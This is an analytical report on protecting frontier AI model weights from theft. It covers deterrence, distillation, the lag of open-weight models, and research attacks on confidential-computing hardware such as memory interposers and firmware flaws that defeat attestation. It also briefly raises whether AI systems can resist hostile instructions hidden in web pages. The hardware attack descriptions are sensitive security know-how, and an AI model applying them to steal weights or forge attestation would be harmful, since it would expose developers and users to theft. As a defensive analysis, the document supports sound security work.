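Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the results. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to laboratories and governments. Two of its founders, who own shares in the company, helped write the agenda, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The agenda discloses these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether they had influenced the method or recommendations.

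The experts consulted, not Irregular, rated importance and effort, but researchers on the project counted the existing efforts, and those counts affect cost-effectiveness. Auditing and red-team specifications, both close to what Irregular sells, did well on cost-effectiveness. The result could still be right, but this is a reason to want a larger panel with no stake in it.

### Adapting existing standards

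Auditors need a standard to check a company against. Several exist, but Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether anyone meets them. Reliable tools for testing many AI-specific attacks don't exist yet, and according to the agenda, some kinds of assessment will probably need technical breakthroughs. Even the case for auditing therefore depends partly on research.

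*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines how well the most widely used security standards fit a data centre that trains advanced models. It covers only sites with one owner and one user. It concludes that the standards work in the environments they were designed for and that many of their requirements still apply, but that they were not designed for AI training.

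Companies usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves their network. Inside a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data over high-speed links that have no points where a security tool could inspect or block the traffic. Even if an operator added such points, ordinary monitoring tools might not keep up. Someone would have to develop new equipment or find another way to detect an intruder.

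The standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the portable copies of a partly trained model that a training program saves so that it can resume after a failure. Even if a company carefully guards the finished weights, an attacker could steal a nearly finished version from a storage system that the company's engineers regard as a backup. This gap is easier to close, because the company can apply the strict access and integrity controls it already uses elsewhere.

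The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with a strict set of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and writing an overlay for AI training. An overlay adapts a general standard to a particular kind of system by specifying which requirements to keep, change or add. With a shared overlay, laboratories would not each have to invent their own rules, and auditors could compare companies more easily.

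NIST is taking a similar approach. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) builds on the institute's guidance for supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres in many ways. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, then look for threats that the supercomputer guidance doesn't cover. The access zone, for example, handles much more work in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September.

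The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a related initiative, so it would do little against a bribed technician. Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as groundwork for future guidelines, and companies would be free to ignore it. It is hard to require companies to apply known methods fully, or to check that they have, while the relevant standard is unfinished.

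### Layers and shared flaws

A laboratory that applied these methods would have several defences that a thief must get past in turn. Suppose a thief has to use a stolen account, run a program that isn't on the approved list, and get the weights past a cap on outgoing data, and that each defence has a 0.3 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Together the defences would stop about 97% of such attempts, compared with 70% for any one of them alone.

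If any one of the three failing were enough to expose the weights, as in the forty-component calculation, the thief's chance of getting them would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

Real laboratories combine layered defences with multiple copies of their weights. If a company keeps copies in a training cluster, a data centre that serves customers and a backup store, a thief needs to reach only one. If each copy has three independent layers around it and a 0.027 chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.973³, or about 0.08. Deleting two of the copies would reduce that to 0.027 without any new technology.

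A flaw that defeats every layer at once is harder to deal with. The table starts with the three layers around a single copy and adds a 5% chance that the attacker has such a flaw.

| Defences around one copy | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no shared flaw | 0.027 |
| Three layers, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.076 |
| Four layers, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.058 |
| Three layers, each half as likely to fail, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.053 |
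| Three layers, 2.5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.051 |

If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw, the risk cannot fall below 5%, however many layers the laboratory adds. Halving the chance of a shared flaw reduces the risk slightly more than making all three layers twice as reliable.

In AI data centres, several layers of defence depend on some of the same parts. Each server typically contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or replace its built-in software even when its main processor is off. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who compromises these controllers, or the systems that distribute work and updates, may be able to spread across a whole cluster. Such an attacker might disable the approved-program list and the cap on outgoing data at the same time.

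The recommended protections are familiar: isolating the management network, restricting who can reach it, monitoring it where possible and vetting its software suppliers. They make a shared flaw harder to reach but do not remove it. Using different equipment for each layer would help, but laboratories have limited choice because only a few companies make specialised AI hardware.

Against criminals, layers made from ordinary products are probably independent enough, because few criminal groups know of an undisclosed flaw in the one part that all the layers share. A state has the resources to look for such a flaw. The case for new foundations is strongest against states, although it supports replacing or shrinking the shared parts rather than rebuilding everything. A state can also keep trying. Even with no shared flaw, ten independent campaigns, each with a 2.7% chance of success, would have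 about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once.

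## The case for assuming that some theft will succeed

Even if laboratories reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, as the SL5 Task Force hopes, states have at least another year, and probably two or three, to attack defences that reviewers think they can beat. Some specialists conclude that better security is necessary but won't be enough. They also want governments and companies to deter theft, detect it and limit what a thief gains from it.

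### Whether "state-proof" security exists

Others doubt that the defences will ever be good enough. In one online exchange, a participant argued that a laboratory whose AI speeds up the laboratory's research tenfold would need "state-proof" security. Someone who used to work in formal security replied that no such thing exists. The first participant then defined it more modestly as security with an 80 to 90% chance of preventing the theft for two years, even if China made it one of its top three cyberattacks of the year. The former practitioner thought even that was unrealistic for a file in constant use.

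The practitioner had also seen clients ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only means of getting it, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. The practitioner expected laboratories to do the same with SL5, because the isolation it requires would nearly shut them down and let a less careful rival take the lead. RAND's design for isolated data centres suggests that this prediction is too pessimistic for systems with a few government users, though it is more plausible for a company with millions of customers.

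The risk of theft would remain high even if every laboratory met the modest definition. Suppose three companies hold models of similar value, and each has an 85% chance of keeping its weights from being stolen for two years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.85³, or about 61%, so there is a 39% chance that a state steals at least one model.

### What deterrence would involve

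The experts behind the July 2026 agenda rated a national deterrence strategy as the most important project. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States write two documents for this strategy. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide government agencies after a theft or sabotage. A short public statement, deliberately less specific, would warn foreign governments to expect consequences, such as economic sanctions.

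Before officials can write either document, someone has to work out which responses fit which acts. Stealing weights, damaging a data centre, tampering with a supplier's products and coercing an employee might each call for a different penalty. Lawyers would need to establish what the government can already do and where it needs new legislation. No office has the job of extending deterrence to AI, and the government has made no clear commitment to protect assets that mostly belong to private companies.

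A hypothetical example shows how likely a penalty must be to deter theft. A state values a stolen model at $1 billion, would spend $100 million on the operation and has a 50% chance of success. Before any penalty, its expected gain is 0.5 × $1 billion − $100 million, or $400 million. A penalty worth $2 billion, imposed whether or not the theft succeeds, would deter the state only if it thought the penalty was more than 20% likely. If the state expects a 60% chance that the United States identifies it and a 30% chance that the United States then acts, the chance of a penalty is 18%, and the theft is still worth trying.

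If better security halves the thief's chance of success, the expected gain falls to $150 million, and a 7.5% chance of the penalty is enough to deter the theft. Deterrence is therefore more useful as an addition to good defences than as a replacement for them.

Both probabilities are hard to raise. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government usually finds out who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. The accused state can deny everything, and publishing the best evidence may expose the intelligence source it came from.

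Deterrence depends on whether attackers believe the United States will act. A precise threat is easier to believe, but it commits the government in advance. A president who had promised a particular sanction might have to choose between escalating a dispute on contested evidence and showing that the threat was empty. A vaguer threat avoids this problem but may not deter anyone. Gekker and colleagues also warn that declaring AI systems to be strategic assets could alert attackers that the systems are valuable and vulnerable. They aim only to make attacks rarer and less severe.

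### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival imitate a model without access to its weights, by training on its answers to many prompts. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

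In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3.

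American companies restrict access from China, so the firms buy it through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, so no single company can easily see the whole campaign. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. The firms also check the quality of the answers in case the provider has started tampering with them.

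The agencies' three main recommendations are that American companies detect suspicious use, subtly tamper with their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with each other. All three are defensive, and none penalises the suspected distillers. The April memo had not mentioned tighter controls on chip exports either. A commentary in Lawfare suggested a political reason, since President Trump was due to meet President Xi a little over two weeks later. A state considering stealing model weights might conclude that the United States would hesitate to punish even a thief it had identified. However, distillation mainly breaks a provider's terms of use, and the government might respond more harshly to a break-in.

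The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mismatch doesn't refute the accusation, but a government that wants to deny the accusation could cite it.

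How much distillation helps is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold. That probably doesn't make up for having ten times less computing power, as many Chinese companies do. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

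### Methods are harder to lock up than weights

A laboratory that stopped both distillation and the theft of weights could still lose its methods, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a roughly 2.8-fold reduction each year. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's unpublished advances could get the same result with about a third of the computing power.

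Most of the 44 attack methods in RAND's July 2026 study also apply to weights, and all fall into the same nine categories. Six are specific to know-how, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing details out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former staff. Twenty experts took part in the study, and those at its workshop consistently named human intelligence work as their top concern. They also judged that amateurs could use several of the methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords.

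The first two of the study's five levels of protection are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying documents and closer monitoring of insiders. The fourth requires staff to work in shielded rooms and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth bans remote work on the protected methods and includes living quarters on site. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether the more elaborate physical measures were worth the cost, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

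RAND's main principle, compartmentalisation, is based on the assumption that some thefts will succeed. Each researcher learns only the methods that their own work requires, so a planted or bribed employee can't give away all of them. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartmentalisation makes this harder.

For the fourth level, RAND also suggests "canary traps", pieces of deliberate misinformation. A laboratory could give each team a slightly different false detail about a training method. If one version turned up at a competitor, the laboratory would know that a leak had occurred and which team to investigate. The traps would help more with detecting a leak than with identifying the thief.

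A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, while a stolen method improves every later model the thief trains, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For a state with a strong AI industry, the method may be more useful than the weights.

### How far downloadable models trail

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can get a capable model without stealing or distilling one. If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, protecting a leading model's weights keeps its abilities scarce for only a few months.

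Several groups have measured the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has published several estimates, most recently in *Open-weight models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, as described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

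| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | April | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Average of the best models | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in hacking skill seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure does not suggest that the gap has closed further, although the two groups use different tests. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

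How far Chinese AI models trail American ones depends on the test, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot released K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models to date (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Ten weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink.

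K3's hacking results were less impressive. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. On this evidence, Amodei's estimate may still have been about right. However, K3 got much further than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps, and K3's safeguards did nothing to block the attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

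### What protecting the weights still achieves

Those who put security first reply that a delay of a few months is worth having. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. If a thief had released an equally skilled model six months earlier, software makers would have had six months less to speed up their updates, and nobody could have recalled the weights once they were public.

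A distilled model is also less useful than a stolen one, which keeps all of the original's ability. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, it scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%. Epoch AI adds that a distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and that its developer probably still has to do large-scale training by trial and error to make it reason well.

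Distillation also requires the ability to query the model. If a laboratory keeps its best model for its own research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, a rival can't query it and would have to steal the weights. The lags in the table are measured against models that outsiders can use, so they understate what security would protect in that case.

Deterrence also can't work against a thief whom nobody identifies. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a state that runs the stolen model in secret gives outsiders little reason to suspect it. American companies could detect distillation because the requests went through their own servers. To detect the theft of weights, they would need good monitoring inside their own networks, a known method that laboratories have yet to apply fully. Preparing for theft therefore saves a laboratory less security work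 than it might seem to.

### Six questions that divide the positions

How much a laboratory has to rely on deterrence and damage control depends on how good its defences can become, and on that the three positions disagree over six questions:

1. Can hardware keep weights and user data secret from someone who controls the machine, or who can take the chip apart?
2. Can cryptography let a computer run a large model on encrypted data fast enough to be useful?
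3. Can engineers free the software that protects the weights of exploitable flaws, or can they only hope to find the flaws before attackers do?
4. Can a laboratory that sends answers to customers all day stop an intruder from sending the weights out as well?
5. Can an AI system read web pages, emails and other outside material without obeying hostile instructions hidden in them?
6. Will companies accept what strong security demands of their people and budgets, and can they have it in place before a state takes the models that matter most?

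## Can hardware hide data from whoever controls the machine?

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips that support confidential computing, which encrypts or isolates data while a program works on it. A cloud company's administrators, or a hacker who has taken over their accounts, can then run the program but should not be able to read the data it handles.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least five attacks on hardware designed to hide data from whoever controls the machine. Three needed cheap equipment attached to a server's memory, and two needed only software. Manufacturers can patch some of the flaws behind these attacks, but others will remain for the life of the chips.

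### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's notes, and the model's developer rents its servers from a cloud company. The servers combine Intel processors with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. With the protections that Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the request would go roughly like this:

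1. **Start-up.** The server starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. Normally the hypervisor can read its memory. Here the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. It also computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the software.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to Intel. The GPU produces a similar report that traces back to Nvidia. The doctor's software and the developer each check that the reports are genuine and that the measurement matches the software they expect.
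3. **Key release.** The developer has stored the weights in encrypted form. Its key server now sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which it would refuse to do if a check had failed.
4. **The link to the GPU.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and leaves them in a shared staging area, because the GPU cannot read the protected memory directly. The GPU fetches and decrypts them.
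5. **The request.** The doctor's software encrypts the notes with a key that only the virtual machine shares. They reach the GPU by the same route as the weights.
6. **The answer.** The GPU computes on readable numbers. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt what they send each other. The answer returns to the virtual machine, which encrypts it for the doctor.

Intel calls its protected virtual machines TDX, and AMD calls its equivalent SEV-SNP. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

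Sources disagree about whether a model's weights are encrypted while they are in the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Blackwell chips would encrypt this memory, but at the time no cloud company offered them in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that access controls protect the weights, which are stored unencrypted on both Blackwell and the previous generation because encrypting every read would be too slow. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes a firewall instead of encryption. The newer accounts are probably right, in which case an attacker who got past the access controls could read the weights without breaking any encryption. Physically tapping the memory would still be difficult because its chips are in the same sealed package as the GPU.

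Outsiders cannot easily check the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's previous generation, reports that a lack of transparency makes it hard to judge whether the system meets its security requirements.

### The cost in speed

The GPU itself hardly slows down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a Blackwell B300. Nearly all the delay comes from transfers between the processor and the GPU, which are slow to set up and mostly have to wait in a queue.

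Asad and Grunseid traced one delay to its source on a B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip. The processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. A widely used program for running models sent about 185 commands per step, with each step producing the next token for every user. This added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. Bundling the commands so that the GPU receives them all at once reduces this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the time per step from 2.4 times normal to 1.04 times.

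| Task | Chips | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Answering requests, patched software | One B200 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Answering requests, 229-billion-weight model, tuned | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Same model, tuned | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% |
| Answering requests, various settings | B300 | 13 to 27% |

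The B300 figures come from Yin and Wang and the rest from Asad and Grunseid. The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the performance loss in one test by switching off a feature. It normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 in confidential mode. A 30-line patch recovered up to 92% of the loss under heavy load. If it recovered 92% across their whole range, the remaining loss would be 1 to 2%, close to what Asad and Grunseid found on tuned systems.

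Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have a reason to report that the overhead is small. Yin and Wang also ran most tests only once. But they published the large losses along with the fixes, and the two pairs agree on the cause.

Encryption reduces performance more when answers are short. On eight B200 GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange the most encrypted data while they process the question, which is a larger share of the work when the answer is short. Faster chips also lose more. The same software lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, which finishes its work sooner and then waits for the same slow link. Software makers will probably have to tune their programs again for each generation of chips.

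Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave confidential mode off when a finished model serves customers. The slowdown matters more in training, where a laboratory would lose 10 to 13% of a cluster's output, but training clusters also hold the checkpoints and the newest weights.

### Private AI clouds and whom their users trust

Several companies have built services on these ideas so that people can use large models without showing their data to the provider's staff. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them. An iPhone will not send data to a server whose software is missing from a public log. Google followed in 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Meta built Private Processing,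 which uses AMD and Nvidia chips, so that WhatsApp can summarise messages that Meta is not supposed to read.

Users of these services have to trust fewer people than users of an ordinary chatbot, but still quite a few. First, they have to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind every attestation report and could sign a false one. When Apple makes the chip, runs the server and writes the software that checks the report, attestation mainly protects users from intruders and individual employees. It protects them much less from a decision by Apple, or from a government that could compel Apple to act. Publishing the software helps, since a secret change would have to get past the log. Meta depends on other companies' chips, which divides control, but it writes the app that checks the reports.

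The company that makes a European hospital's chips is usually foreign and subject to foreign law. For that reason, researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, have questioned whether confidential computing can provide real digital sovereignty, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

Attestation also covers only part of a large system. On a B300 server, Nvidia's switches connect the GPUs, and the cloud company's software controls the switches. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the processor and the GPUs but not that software or the routes it has programmed. Encryption on the links should still limit what a misconfigured switch exposes.

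These services address only half of the problem, because the provider owns the model and doesn't need to hide the weights from itself. A developer that runs its model in a cloud company's data centre must hide the weights from that company, but still depends on it to keep strangers away from the servers. The attacks of the past year have made that dependence much more visible.

### Attacks on the memory modules

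A server's main memory sits on removable modules, so someone can put a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its socket. The board can monitor or interfere with everything that passes between them. Memory encryption was meant to defeat this kind of attack.

Battering RAM, an attack from October 2025, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. When a switch is flipped, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works against both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. It does not work on DDR5, the current generation, because DDR5 receives commands differently.

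*TEE.fail* describes an attack that works on DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device only reads memory traffic, but this can reveal a lot because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If a memory cell holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who has seen both encrypted versions can tell them apart without decrypting anything.

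The researchers used this on the Intel software that certifies attestation keys. When the software signs something, it processes a secret key a few bits at a time and fetches the matching table entry for each group of bits. They recorded the encrypted form of every entry and saw which ones the software fetched, which let them reconstruct the key from a single signature. The server was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it trustworthy.

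With that key they could sign a report for any software on any computer. Attestation is supposed to let customers trust machines they have never seen, so one stolen key does harm far beyond the server it came from. The team also passed Nvidia's check while running an unprotected program, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked without breaking the GPU because its report was not firmly linked to the processor's.

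In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that changes what the memory contains. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts that cost $159 for one device. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a short visit to install the device. After that, the attack runs remotely.

The board blocks chosen writes to memory. It causes an error in a command on its way to the memory module, so the module discards the command. It also blocks the warning that the module sends back, so the processor doesn't detect the failure. If a program changes a user's permission from "administrator" to "guest" and the board blocks that write, the memory still contains "administrator", correctly encrypted.

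On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have erased old data from a new page table, which lists the memory a virtual machine may use. The data left behind, which they had prepared, gave their own virtual machine access to any address in the server. They then tried to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation report looked normal.

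TDX has a stronger optional mode that blocks this theft. Even in that mode, the researchers could give their own malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. A customer who checked the report would then send secrets to the malicious machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data from it.

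### How the makers replied

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will protect against attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, AMD wrote that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the platforms concerned. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update could not change the encryption engine in existing processors.

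The makers have a point, because they designed server products for guarded buildings and their technical documents state this limit. Few office workers could open a server in a locked hall. But cloud companies and their customers often describe the same products as protection from the cloud provider itself, whose technicians can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that went further and let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it passed attestation.

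A $159 interposer is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, so price no longer limits who can try to steal model weights this way. Reaching the right server and taking control of its software remain difficult. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access that a government compels, all of which a state can arrange more easily than an amateur.

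### Why the processor cannot tell that its data are old

DDRop works because the processors lack a guarantee called freshness. They can decrypt what they read, but they cannot check whether it is the latest value they wrote. Early SGX chips had this guarantee, but Intel gave it up to protect much larger memories.

The usual way to detect when someone has replaced data in memory with an older copy is a hash tree. The processor divides memory into 64-byte blocks and computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each. It packs eight of these 8-byte hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats this until one block is left. It keeps that last block on the chip, where nobody can tamper with it. When the processor reads data, it recomputes the hashes along the path to the top. If the data is an older copy, the hashes won't match the stored ones.

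Early SGX chips protected about 128 MB, or 2²⁷ bytes, which is 2²¹ blocks of 64 bytes. Each level of the tree has an eighth as many blocks as the one below, so the tree needs 21 ÷ 3 = 7 levels. A server with 1 TB has 2⁴⁰ bytes, or 2³⁴ blocks, so it needs 34 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.3 levels, rounded up to 12.

| | 128 MB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of data | 2.1 million | 17.2 billion |
| Levels in the tree | 7 | 12 |
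| Space for the tree | 18 MB | 146 GB |
| Extra reads if the chip can keep 5 MB of the tree | 1 | 5 |

The last row matters most for speed. A processor can keep the small upper levels of the tree in its fast on-chip memory and stop checking when it reaches one of them. With 5 MB set aside, only the lowest level of the small tree doesn't fit, so one read from memory can become two. In the large tree, the five lowest levels don't fit, so one read can become six. Each write also has to update the path. Real programs often do better than this because they reuse nearby data, but a large AI service moves so much data that a cloud company would not welcome the slowdown.

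Designers can make the tree wider. If each block in the tree covers 64 blocks below it, 1 TB needs only 6 levels, but the processor has to use much shorter hashes or small counters to fit 64 of them in a block.

A different approach protects the connection between the processor and the memory. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan et al., 2023) proposes adding a small amount of logic to one chip on each memory module. The processor and that chip both count the messages they exchange and use the count to encrypt a check value that travels with the data. If a device inserted between them drops a write, the two counts no longer agree and later reads should fail the check. In simulations, SecDDR ran within 1% of the speed of memory with encryption alone, and on average 18.8% faster than memory protected by a 64-way hash tree.

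If those figures hold up in real servers, freshness is practical without a scientific breakthrough, but processor and memory makers would have to agree on a change to a standard product and then manufacture it, which takes years. The memory chip would also join the trusted computing base. SecDDR would not by itself stop TEE.fail, which uses a board that only records memory traffic and drops none of it. Processors would also need encryption that produces different scrambled bytes each time the same data is encrypted, and Chuang and colleagues think that doing this for a terabyte of memory requires more research.

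### Attacks that need no visit

Mior and Skyfall, two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that became public in the same week of November 2026, need no physical access. SEV-SNP users have more reason to worry about them than about interposers, because an intruder could use them remotely.

*Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes an attack on a server while it is starting. A security processor on AMD's chip first fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. The researchers rerouted these writes to a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the expected values when the security processor appeared to check them, so start-up finished without an error even though part of the real table was never set up. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections, read and alter a victim's memory, and forge attestation reports. Reading and writing the victim's memory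 worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

An attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the server. This is extensive access, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker who has it. The team tested one processor from the latest generation and considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

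*Skyfall*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes a side-channel attack on AMD's processors. To save time, these processors guess where in their fast memory a value will be, using a short tag computed from its address. Different addresses can have the same tag, and the team shows that an attacker can use such a collision to read data that should be inaccessible. The researchers made a protected virtual machine fail to start, which left part of its saved state in the fast memory, and recovered values from it. In another test, they obtained a disk-encryption key, though they made this easier by pausing the virtual machine at the right moment.

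AMD treated both Skyfall and Mior as flaws in its products. It lists updates dated 12 August for each, and planned to send server makers the complete firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to release the update before they can install it, so many servers were probably still exposed when the details came out. Attestation helps because a report can show which firmware version a machine runs, and a developer can refuse to release its key to a machine with outdated firmware.

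Some of the researchers had already corrupted the same table during start-up with two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked didn't address. Three failures at the same step suggest that AMD should redesign how the table is set up instead of patching each flaw separately. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD also published more than 50 advisories in November, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, though most were unrelated to confidential computing.

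### Knowing which machine has answered

An accurate attestation report about a secure machine is of limited use if the customer's data go to a different machine. Web browsers and apps normally encrypt connections with a protocol called TLS, and "attested TLS" adds an attestation report while the connection is being made. The report describes the server's software but doesn't necessarily show whose building the server is in.

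Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed such protocols formally and found that an attacker can divert a connection to a different server. The attacker must control part of the network and have a machine's attestation key. The key can come from any machine in the world, according to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home with TEE.fail's equipment and then impersonate a well-guarded data centre.

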